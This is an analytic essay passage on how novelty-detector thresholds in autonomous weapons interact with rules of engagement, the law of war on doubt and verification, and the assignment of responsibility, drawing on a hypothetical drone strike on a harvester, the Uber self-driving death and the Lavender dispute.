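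Translating the text is the difficult part. Real rules of engagement mostly permit attacks, but the governor allows an attack only when a constraint requires it. The translator has to turn "may attack convoys" into "must attack convoys", or the drone will never fire. That change removes a soldier's freedom to hold fire for an unwritten reason. The translator also has to decide how many metres count as near a cemetery and which constraints to activate, because the governor does not enforce inactive prohibitions.

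A lawyer may be unable to check the logical formula, and a programmer may not notice what the original wording left open. US commands can already set up a planning cell in which operations officers and a military lawyer draft rules of engagement. It would be sensible to add an engineer who knows the detector, so that the cell can translate the rules together. The cell could also test the finished constraints on examples before the mission.

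A later design, described in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022), makes this checking easier by representing a mission as a chart of goals that both people and software can read. Each goal can succeed, fail, or be stopped because continuing would break a constraint, and the chart shows what the vehicle does next in each case. For example, the vehicle might have to consult a commander before using lethal force. Software can then prove that no route through the chart breaks a constraint.

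The proof assumes that the vehicle can recognise when it is about to break a rule. A drone that mistakes a harvester for a howitzer can't, so it would continue along a route that the software had proved safe. A novelty flag could be one of the events that make the drone consult the commander, but it would help only if the detector flagged the harvester as novel.

### Familiar vehicles that nobody may attack

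A novelty score also can't show whether a target is lawful. In the toy model, a vehicle that scores just below −0.37 has about a 99.9% chance of being familiar. Someone could easily misread that as a 99.9% chance that the drone is allowed to attack it.

Suppose 200 trucks on the road are of a type that both the enemy army and an aid agency drive, and 20 of them belong to the agency. The network has trained on that type, so all 200 are familiar. The detector flags about 7% of them at a threshold of 1.45 and about 64% at −0.37. But it flags the army's trucks and the agency's trucks at the same rate, so one in ten of the unflagged trucks belongs to the agency at any threshold.

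A real howitzer may be off limits because its crew is surrendering or because it belongs to a friendly army that uses the same model. A new type of enemy rocket launcher may be lawful to attack even though it is unfamiliar to the detector. The detector helps to establish whether the classifier has identified the type of vehicle correctly, but other evidence has to establish whose it is and what it is doing.

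### The law on doubt and precautions

Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law of war, but they cannot permit what it forbids. The main text of that law is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), its articles 51 and 57 are particularly relevant to autonomous weapons. Article 51 protects civilians from attack, and article 57 sets out the precautions an attacker must take.

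Two other articles deal with doubt. Under article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally have a civilian purpose, such as houses and schools, when an attacker doubts whether the enemy is using them for military action. Article 50 clearly covers the harvester's driver. The harvester itself is a less obvious case, because the drone has misidentified it, whereas article 52 covers doubt about how an object is being used. But Schmitt and Schauss think that doubt can also rule out attacks on objects that article 52 doesn't mention.

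Neither article specifies how much doubt is too much. The treaty's negotiators discussed the question and left it open. Schmitt and Schauss conclude that an attack can be lawful despite some doubt, since otherwise armies could hardly fight, but that speculation is never enough to justify one. Between those limits, the acceptable level of doubt depends on the circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law. When Schmitt and Schauss wrote, the US law-of-war manual did not accept these two presumptions as custom, a position they considered mistaken. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the manual's July 2023 edition requires attackers to confirm that the person or object is the intended target.

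Article 57 bears more directly on the threshold because it requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher write that if a weapon can distinguish military aircraft from civilian ones, using it with the relevant sensors off where civilian aircraft might be present would clearly be unlawful. Setting the threshold so high that the detector never flags anything is much like switching it off, so a commander who chose that setting for a mission near a village would have trouble defending the choice.

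The duty may call for a lower threshold than the cost formula gives. On the original strike, the least-cost threshold was −0.16, but one operator could keep the average wait to 45 seconds with a threshold as low as −0.36. If that operator has nothing more urgent to do, checking the extra pictures is feasible, and the cost formula would be a weak justification to an investigator for not checking them.

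Sari divides verification into four parts: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding the target's legal status, and establishing which particular person or object is the target. A novelty score mostly helps with judging reliability. Sari also argues that the duty applies to the specific object under attack, not to its category. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't show that an object on the screen is one and not a lorry. The operator of a weapon that finds its own targets therefore can't complete the verification when switching it on.

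According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross holds instead that the operator must complete the verification before launch and that a machine may never make the legal assessment. The two positions have very different consequences for autonomous weapons, but a threshold chosen before take-off does not verify a target under either. A miss rate of 1% describes performance across thousands of vehicles, but the law requires verification of the individual target. The rate becomes less informative about that target as time passes after launch. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* gives the example of a munition that circles until it finds a target and may strike hours or days after activation, miles from where it started.

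### Should certainty have a number?

Schmitt and Thurnher argued that software could, in theory, calculate doubt about whether a person is a combatant. Its estimate of the chance that the person is a combatant would rise if the person held a weapon and fall if the person was the height of a child. The system would hold fire once doubt reached a level that people chose before launch and might later change remotely, for instance after reports of displaced civilians in the area. Schmitt and Thurnher compared such settings to rules of engagement, not legal limits, and expected commanders to make the settings stricter than the law requires, if only because no human would be there to intervene.

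Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, is similarly confident that programmers can write targeting software that respects the law, and adds that it would not get tired, hungry or frightened, but the essay doesn't test this. A paper by Kwik and colleagues describes the opposing view, that only humans can make legal decisions in war because these involve so many subjective judgments.

Schmitt later took a more cautious line. Schmitt and Schauss reject the idea of a single level of certainty that every attack must reach, because commanders accept more doubt about a valuable target than about a minor one. They express this as a formula, in which an attack is justified if

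value of the effect × chance of achieving it > harm from a mistake × chance of causing it.

The chance of achieving the effect is the product of three things: the probability that the identification is right, the probability that the weapon destroys what it hits, and how closely the destruction leads to the effect the commander wants. The chance of harm is the probability that the identification is wrong multiplied by the probability of destruction. If the weapon is equally likely to destroy a howitzer or a harvester, that probability cancels, and the condition becomes

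probability of correct identification > H / (H + N × V),

where H is the harm from a mistake, V is the value of the effect, and N, between 0 and 1, is the link between destruction and effect.

Suppose N is 1 and the howitzer is shelling friendly troops, so the driver's death would be four times as bad as the strike would be useful. The identification then has to be more than 80% certain. If the howitzer is parked far from the front and destroying it is worth only a quarter as much, the required certainty rises to 94%. The formula comes from opponents of a fixed threshold, but it still gives a threshold for each attack. Schmitt and Schauss warn against using it mechanically, since nobody can put an exact number on the value of an attack's effect.

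Other scholars use grades of certainty without percentages. In *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, Corn borrows the standards that US courts apply to police searches and other intrusions. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise the proposal, "reasonable suspicion" would be enough to attack enemy soldiers and military equipment, "probable cause" would be enough for objects that civilians normally use, and civilians who join the fighting would require a preponderance of the evidence. Unconventional targets away from active fighting would require something like clear and convincing proof.

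The philosopher and lawyer Adil Haque also raises the required certainty as the target's military value falls, but more steeply, because Haque thinks killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop someone who may kill one. In the example of the howitzer shelling troops, counting the driver's death double would raise the requirement from 80% to 89%. Schmitt and Schauss object that this brings moral philosophy into a legal test, and prefer to balance military need against humanitarian harm, as existing law does.

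Supporters of numbers can fairly answer the complaint about precision by citing Schmitt and Thurnher, who point out that the law asks for reasonable judgments, not perfect ones, and that a human in combat also has to estimate. A sceptic can reply that a soldier's estimate draws on what is happening at that moment, while a setting reflects what someone expected hours earlier. Adjusting the setting remotely helps only if the radio link works and somebody notices that conditions have changed. Schmitt and Thurnher partly agree, saying that relying on a system generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has gone without human input.

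A novelty detector needs a numerical threshold because software can't compare a score with the words "reasonable certainty". As long as a person identifies every target before an attack, the threshold only determines which vehicles get extra attention, and the person still makes the legal judgment. If the drone attacks unflagged howitzers by itself, nobody judges each target separately, so the novelty threshold and the classifier's confidence cut-off become the working standard of certainty, whatever wording the rules of engagement use. A commander who approves such a mission needs to know how often a harvester would pass both checks, and to decide whether a reasonable person would open fire on that evidence.

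## Who answers for the chosen setting

Philosophers usually hold a person responsible for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what was likely to happen. Devitt (2022) divides control into the freedom to decide and the ability to act on the decision. A person who acts under coercion isn't to blame, and neither is someone who acts on wrong or missing information, unless they kept themselves uninformed.

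People can be at fault without intending harm. Devitt, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, calls people reckless if they foresee the harm and do nothing to prevent it, and negligent if they never consider it. But criminal guilt for an honest mistake about a threshold would be hard to prove, because international criminal law concentrates on intentional acts by individuals.

Responsibility for a threshold can be hard to assign. The person who entered the number may not have known the miss rate, and other people decided which numbers the software would accept.

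### A harvester on a strike

Suppose a developer delivers the detector from the earlier examples with a default threshold of 1.00, the setting with the highest g-mean. Testers approve a range from −0.36 to 1.75. On a strike, the drone refers flagged vehicles to an operator and attacks unflagged howitzers by itself. The operator complains about the number of pictures, so the commander raises the threshold to 1.70. A combine harvester then scores 1.40, so the detector doesn't flag it. The classifier labels it a howitzer, and the drone attacks it and kills the driver.

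Per 1,000 vehicles, the change cuts the operator's alerts from 172 to 56 but raises missed novelties from 3.2 to 7.6. If a miss on a strike counts as much as 500 nuisance alerts, total harm rises from about 1,740 to 3,860.

An inquiry would first ask whether the change affected this harvester. It did, because the harvester's score of 1.40 is above the old threshold and below the new one. Some vehicles that the detector misses at 1.70 also score below the old threshold, so the change didn't affect them.

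| Score of the missed vehicle | Share of misses at 1.70 | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 to 1.70 | 58% | The developer's default |
| −0.16 to 1.00 | 38% | The least-cost threshold for a strike, but not the default |
| Below −0.16 | 4% | Neither |

In about four cases out of ten, the detector would also have missed the vehicle at the default setting. The commander might still have to explain why a strike was flown with the detector at a general-purpose setting, but the people who supplied that setting would also have to explain why they gave no warning.

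Responsibility also depends on what the commander knew. Suppose the screen showed that 38% of unfamiliar vehicles would pass unflagged at a threshold of 1.70, compared with 16% at 1.00, and the commander raised the threshold anyway and took no other precaution. In that case, the commander had both control and knowledge, and acted recklessly.

If the screen showed only the number of alerts, the commander saw the operator's workload fall by two-thirds and saw nothing get worse. Devitt (2023) argues in *Meaningful Human Command* that a commander can't decide freely enough to be morally responsible when others have given them partial information to suit their own agenda. Even if nobody had an agenda here, much of the blame moves to whoever designed or accepted the screen, because they left out the miss rates the testers had measured. Some of it stays with the commander, who should have learned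 in training that the detector misses more at a higher threshold and could have asked how much more. A commander who skipped the training, or closed the page that showed the miss rates, could hardly claim not to have known.

The approved range may have been the bigger mistake. Its limit of 1.75 was for patrols. With the strike limit of −0.21, the software would have rejected even the developer's default. A commander who sees that testers have approved 1.70 may reasonably assume it is safe for the mission at hand. The testers had the control and knowledge to prevent that misunderstanding. They could reply that nobody had told them how many misses were acceptable on a strike, since the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons gives no figure. The inquiry would then have to find out whose job it was to tell them.

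These shares of blame don't have to add up to 100%. If the commander saw the miss rate and ignored it, a careless range from the testers makes them blameworthy too, but doesn't excuse the commander.

The organisation may also be at fault. Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that militaries often describe civilian deaths as accidents, or blame a few bad soldiers, when their own rules and procedures regularly cause such deaths. A threshold is one such rule. Of every thousand vehicles, 20 are unfamiliar, and at a threshold of 1.70 the detector misses more than seven of them. Over enough missions, some wrong strikes are therefore predictable, even though nobody can say which vehicle the drone will hit.

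### Accepting responsibility before launch

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), Arkin, Wagner and Duncan proposed software for assigning responsibility before a mission starts. They were partly answering the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that it would be unjust to hold a commander responsible for what a fully autonomous robot does. They thought the problem could be solved if each person involved knowingly accepted a defined part of the responsibility.

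The "responsibility advisor" works alongside the ethical governor, which blocks attacks that break a rule. The user enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, and a server checks these. The user then picks a mission that a superior has already authorised. The software displays the constraints that oblige the drone to attack. They appear one at a time, in plain language and with related cases from the news, and the user has to accept each constraint. The software then displays any prohibitions that have changed since the user's training. Finally, the user types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

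Overriding the governor takes more effort. To let the drone fire when a constraint forbids it, two people have to enter codes, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The operator first reads and ticks off an explanation of each constraint the attack would break. The system then reports the override to higher authorities, and the design also calls for notifying military lawyers and international authorities. Stopping an attack takes one person and no explanation. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to omit the override that permits firing, so that the system can err only by holding fire.

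The operator shares responsibility with others. The developer answers for the wording of each constraint and whether it is ethically appropriate, and so do the people who write the rules of engagement and translate them into code.

The advisor would probably have missed the change of threshold in the harvester incident. If one of its prohibitions said that the drone must not attack a flagged vehicle until a person has identified it, raising the threshold to 1.70 would not override that rule, but fewer vehicles would be flagged, so the rule would protect fewer of them. To catch such changes, designers would have to make the advisor treat every increase in the threshold as a new constraint that someone must accept, with a description such as "about 38 of every 100 unfamiliar vehicles will pass without a check".

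Arkin and colleagues tested only whether the software worked. An experimenter played an untrained user on two missions, the cemetery scenario from the governor's tests and one based on a video in which a helicopter pilot is told to kill a wounded man. The software displayed the relevant obligations and prohibitions for both. They left it to later experiments to test whether the software makes people follow the rules more closely.

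### Deciding in advance

Devitt proposes a longer process, modelled on the advance care directives used in medicine, which record the treatments a patient would accept if they became unable to decide. An "advance control directive" would record what an autonomous system may do when nobody can usefully supervise it, because it acts too fast, does almost nothing for days on end, or is one of many working at once.

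Before signing the directive, the commander works through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They slow down events that would be over in a second and speed up those that would take days, so that the commander can follow each decision. The directive describes the system, the conditions it can operate in, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It also separates the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander has authorised, and specifies what the system must record for later review.

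For a novelty detector, the directive could give a threshold and a miss rate for each mission, and the conditions under which the crew may depart from them. The commander in the invented incident would then have seen the 38% figure at a desk, with an engineer to explain it and no operator complaining about the alerts. The commander's superiors would have known it too, since Devitt suggests that a higher commander should understand the directive for each system under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for deploying it.

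Devitt acknowledges plenty of evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent, often fail to bring about the outcomes patients wanted, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations cover every possibility. Devitt replies that an autonomous system, unlike a patient, can't change its mind, and that commanders can restrict it to functions they are able to plan for. That is a fair answer about the drone, but conditions on the road can still change. If commanders sign a directive in spring for a road where 2% of vehicles are unfamiliar, and the harvest raises that figure to 20% in August, the directive will be wrong however predictably the drone behaves.

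A medical directive carries more legal weight if the patient understood the treatments and discussed them with doctors repeatedly than if it followed a single conversation. By the same standard, a commander's signature should count for little if the commander had seen only one slide about the detector. Devitt proposes the military version of the directive as a method to develop and reports no trial of it.

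### Signatures without control

Both schemes end with a signature, which makes it easier to blame the signer later. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they only partly controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Devitt calls soldiers in this position "cooked apples". Unlike "bad apples", they meant to behave well, but the system did not give them the information, time or authority to do so.

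Devitt's main example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars while walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's safety settings had been lowered because frequent alerts distracted the test drivers and had taught them to ignore warnings. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. A year earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. According to Devitt, the law held only the driver liable, not Uber or anyone who had made decisions about the safety settings.

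The driver was on the phone at the time, and Devitt accepts that someone watching the road could have prevented the death. But people are poor at watching for rare events. Researchers have known this since British radar operators in the Second World War began missing signals late in their shifts. Uber could have expected a lone driver's attention to wander, and it had chosen the staffing and the alerts.

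Junior staff don't always take all the blame. After a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, the military punished 12 of the 16 personnel involved, including a general. But the charity never learned who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible, and Devitt objects that nobody at a higher level answered for the combination of people and technology that led to the attack.

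One response is to require more signatures. In the harvester incident, the developer would sign for the default and the screen, the testers for the range, and a senior officer for the acceptable miss rate. Headquarters would sign for the decision to give the drone one operator instead of two. This makes it harder to leave all the responsibility with the last person in the chain, but if many people sign, each may assume that someone else has done the checking. Devitt also warns against turning serious decisions into a box-ticking exercise.

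Another option is to find out beforehand whether the person who signs will have any real control. Devitt adapts an interview method for studying decisions made under pressure and adds questions about responsibility. The questions cover when people felt free to apply their own judgment, when they felt capable of making the decision, and when they stopped feeling responsible for it. In trials with the detector, the answers might reveal that commanders never felt able to refuse an operator's request for fewer alerts. But the interviews record feelings, and a commander can feel fully in control of a slider without knowing how it affects the miss rate. It would help to ask each commander to estimate the miss rate at the chosen setting and compare the estimate with the test results.

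Some officers want to answer for decisions that went wrong through no obvious fault of their own. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy, so Ramos authorised fire. It hit the wrong location, two Rangers were wounded, and Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. By his account, he had control but the information was wrong, so he may deserve little blame, but it was still his duty to explain what had happened. A detector's threshold also needs a named person with that duty, and naming someone before the mission doesn't presume guilt.

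Ramos opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat, but thinks that software that pointed out contradictions in the evidence might have changed the outcome that day. A novelty flag is a modest version of such a warning, and raising the detector's threshold removes some of these flags.

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that a final human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. If they are right, more of the responsibility belongs to the people who chose the settings earlier, when they had time to think. The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly in a 2013 case about the Ministry of Defence's duty of care to its own soldiers. According to the judgment, as Devitt quotes it, it is easier to find fault with decisions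 about training or equipment made before deployment than with decisions made in the field. People in the field become harder to blame as earlier decisions constrain them more.

### The dispute over Lavender

The clearest public argument about a movable threshold in war concerns the Israeli military's Lavender system. Lavender reportedly rates people as possible targets, so its scores measure suspicion rather than novelty. Lowering a suspicion threshold marks more people for attack, whereas lowering a novelty threshold flags more vehicles for a person to check.

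*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation published by +972 Magazine on 3 April 2024, reported that the Israeli army had used the Lavender system to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation, intelligence sources said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched the characteristics of known militants. Its training data included some civil defence workers. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), officers reportedly set the score above which a person could be marked as a target.

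According to a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), officers early in the war had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source said that they often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, although the army knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases.

The Israel Defense Forces denied this in a statement to the Guardian, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. Its rules require analysts to verify each target independently, and it assesses the expected civilian harm for each target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the military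 does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

Some evidence goes against the description of Lavender as only a database. In February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division, presented a machine-learning tool for "finding new terrorists" that rated people by their suspected links to militants. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or another tool based on the same technology, but says it could not document when and where the military used such tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. The presentation makes the existence of a scoring tool likely, but it doesn't show how carefully analysts checked the results in the war that followed.

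Who should answer for a wrongly marked person depends on which account is true. If analysts examined each case independently, they had the control and knowledge to catch mistakes and should answer for those they missed. If they had 20 seconds and orders that required no more, they had little control or knowledge, and responsibility lies mainly with whoever chose the threshold and approved the procedure knowing the error rate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says the military likely has a threshold for deciding whether a strike is warranted, and that analysts and commanders must understand how and why a model arrived at both a target and its certainty. A record of each change to the threshold and the time spent on each check would answer most of these questions, but the public has not seen one.

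### What a log has to hold

*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) quotes the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, which make the department's personnel responsible for the "development, deployment and use" of the technology. This covers the department's testers and commanders, and any of its staff who helped develop the detector, but it doesn't divide the responsibility among them. To divide it after an incident, investigators need to know what each person decided and what they could see at the time.

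| Log entry | In the harvester incident | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new values | 1.00 and 1.70 | Whether the change affected this vehicle |
| Time | 40 minutes before the strike | Which setting was in force, and whether it was left over from another mission |
| Person | The commander, at the operator's request | Who made the choice and who pressed for it |
| Reason | "Too many alerts" | Whether anyone considered the misses |
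| Software version | The version installed that morning | What a score of 1.70 meant on that day |
| Approved range | −0.36 to 1.75 for all missions, with the approver's name | Whether the limits were too wide, and who set them |
| Figures on the screen | Number of alerts only | What the commander could have known |
| Score and label of each vehicle | 1.40, "howitzer" | Whether another threshold would have caught it |

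The first six entries are enough to reconstruct the choice. The figures on the screen matter most for fairness, because without them investigators can't tell a commander who ignored the miss rate from one who never saw it. Investigators also need the scores of unflagged vehicles, such as the harvester, for the comparison with the default.

Whoever changes the setting should give the reason in their own words, since people using a drop-down menu would soon just pick the first option. The unit should copy the entry to a second place before the drone attacks, in case the drone doesn't come back. The person who changed the setting shouldn't be able to edit the record, because they may later have a motive to alter it.

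A log that covers only the crew would create the problem Devitt describes, because it would record the commander's actions in detail and omit everyone else's. The log should also include the decisions about the default, the range, the screen and the number of operators.

### A proposal for documented delegation

Some governments already require part of this. Australia's defence policy calls for an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each function that uses AI, and for a written record whenever that officer delegates authority or hands over accountability. The policy also says accountability cannot pass to a technology, a principle states had affirmed for weapons in UN talks in 2019.

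*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposed software to enforce such rules. Each AI system would have a register entry tying it to a legally responsible person or organisation, in this case the defence department. Digital documents attached to the entry would name the Accountable Officer and state how much authority that officer has delegated. Authority could only narrow as it passed down the chain of command. Before the system acted, separate software would compare the action with the documents, then allow it, refuse it or refer it to a named officer, and record the result.

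The mission plan would be one of these documents. A planner would write it as an ordinary military order and attach machine-readable rules to particular paragraphs, and the system would record the officer who approved the plan as the person who set its limits. Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. The drone carries some of the rules on a dedicated chip, which blocks any manoeuvre that would break them, even when the radio link is down. When the link returns, the drone sends back a record of each decision. The drone loses its authority to fly the mission when it reaches the limits set in the plan.

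A threshold would fit into this scheme easily. The Accountable Officer could authorize the strike commander to set any threshold between −0.36 and −0.21, and a patrol commander to go as high as 1.75. The strike commander's request for 1.70 would then have gone to a more senior officer, whose name and answer would be on record. The scheme could also require two officers to agree before certain kinds of attack, and it could reveal whether someone had retrained the detector since its legal review.

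The records would show who had authority, but not who understood the decision. If the senior officer had approved 1.70 without seeing the miss rate, every document would be in order, but the harvester's driver would still have died. The planner could prevent such an approval by writing a rule that any request to change the threshold must be rejected unless it states the miss rate for the new setting.

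Blycha and colleagues leave the use of their system in lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and they list practical testing as an open question. An armed force could adopt the parts that matter most for a threshold before the rest is ready. It could name an Accountable Officer for the detector, write down how far each commander may move the setting, and keep the log with software it already has.
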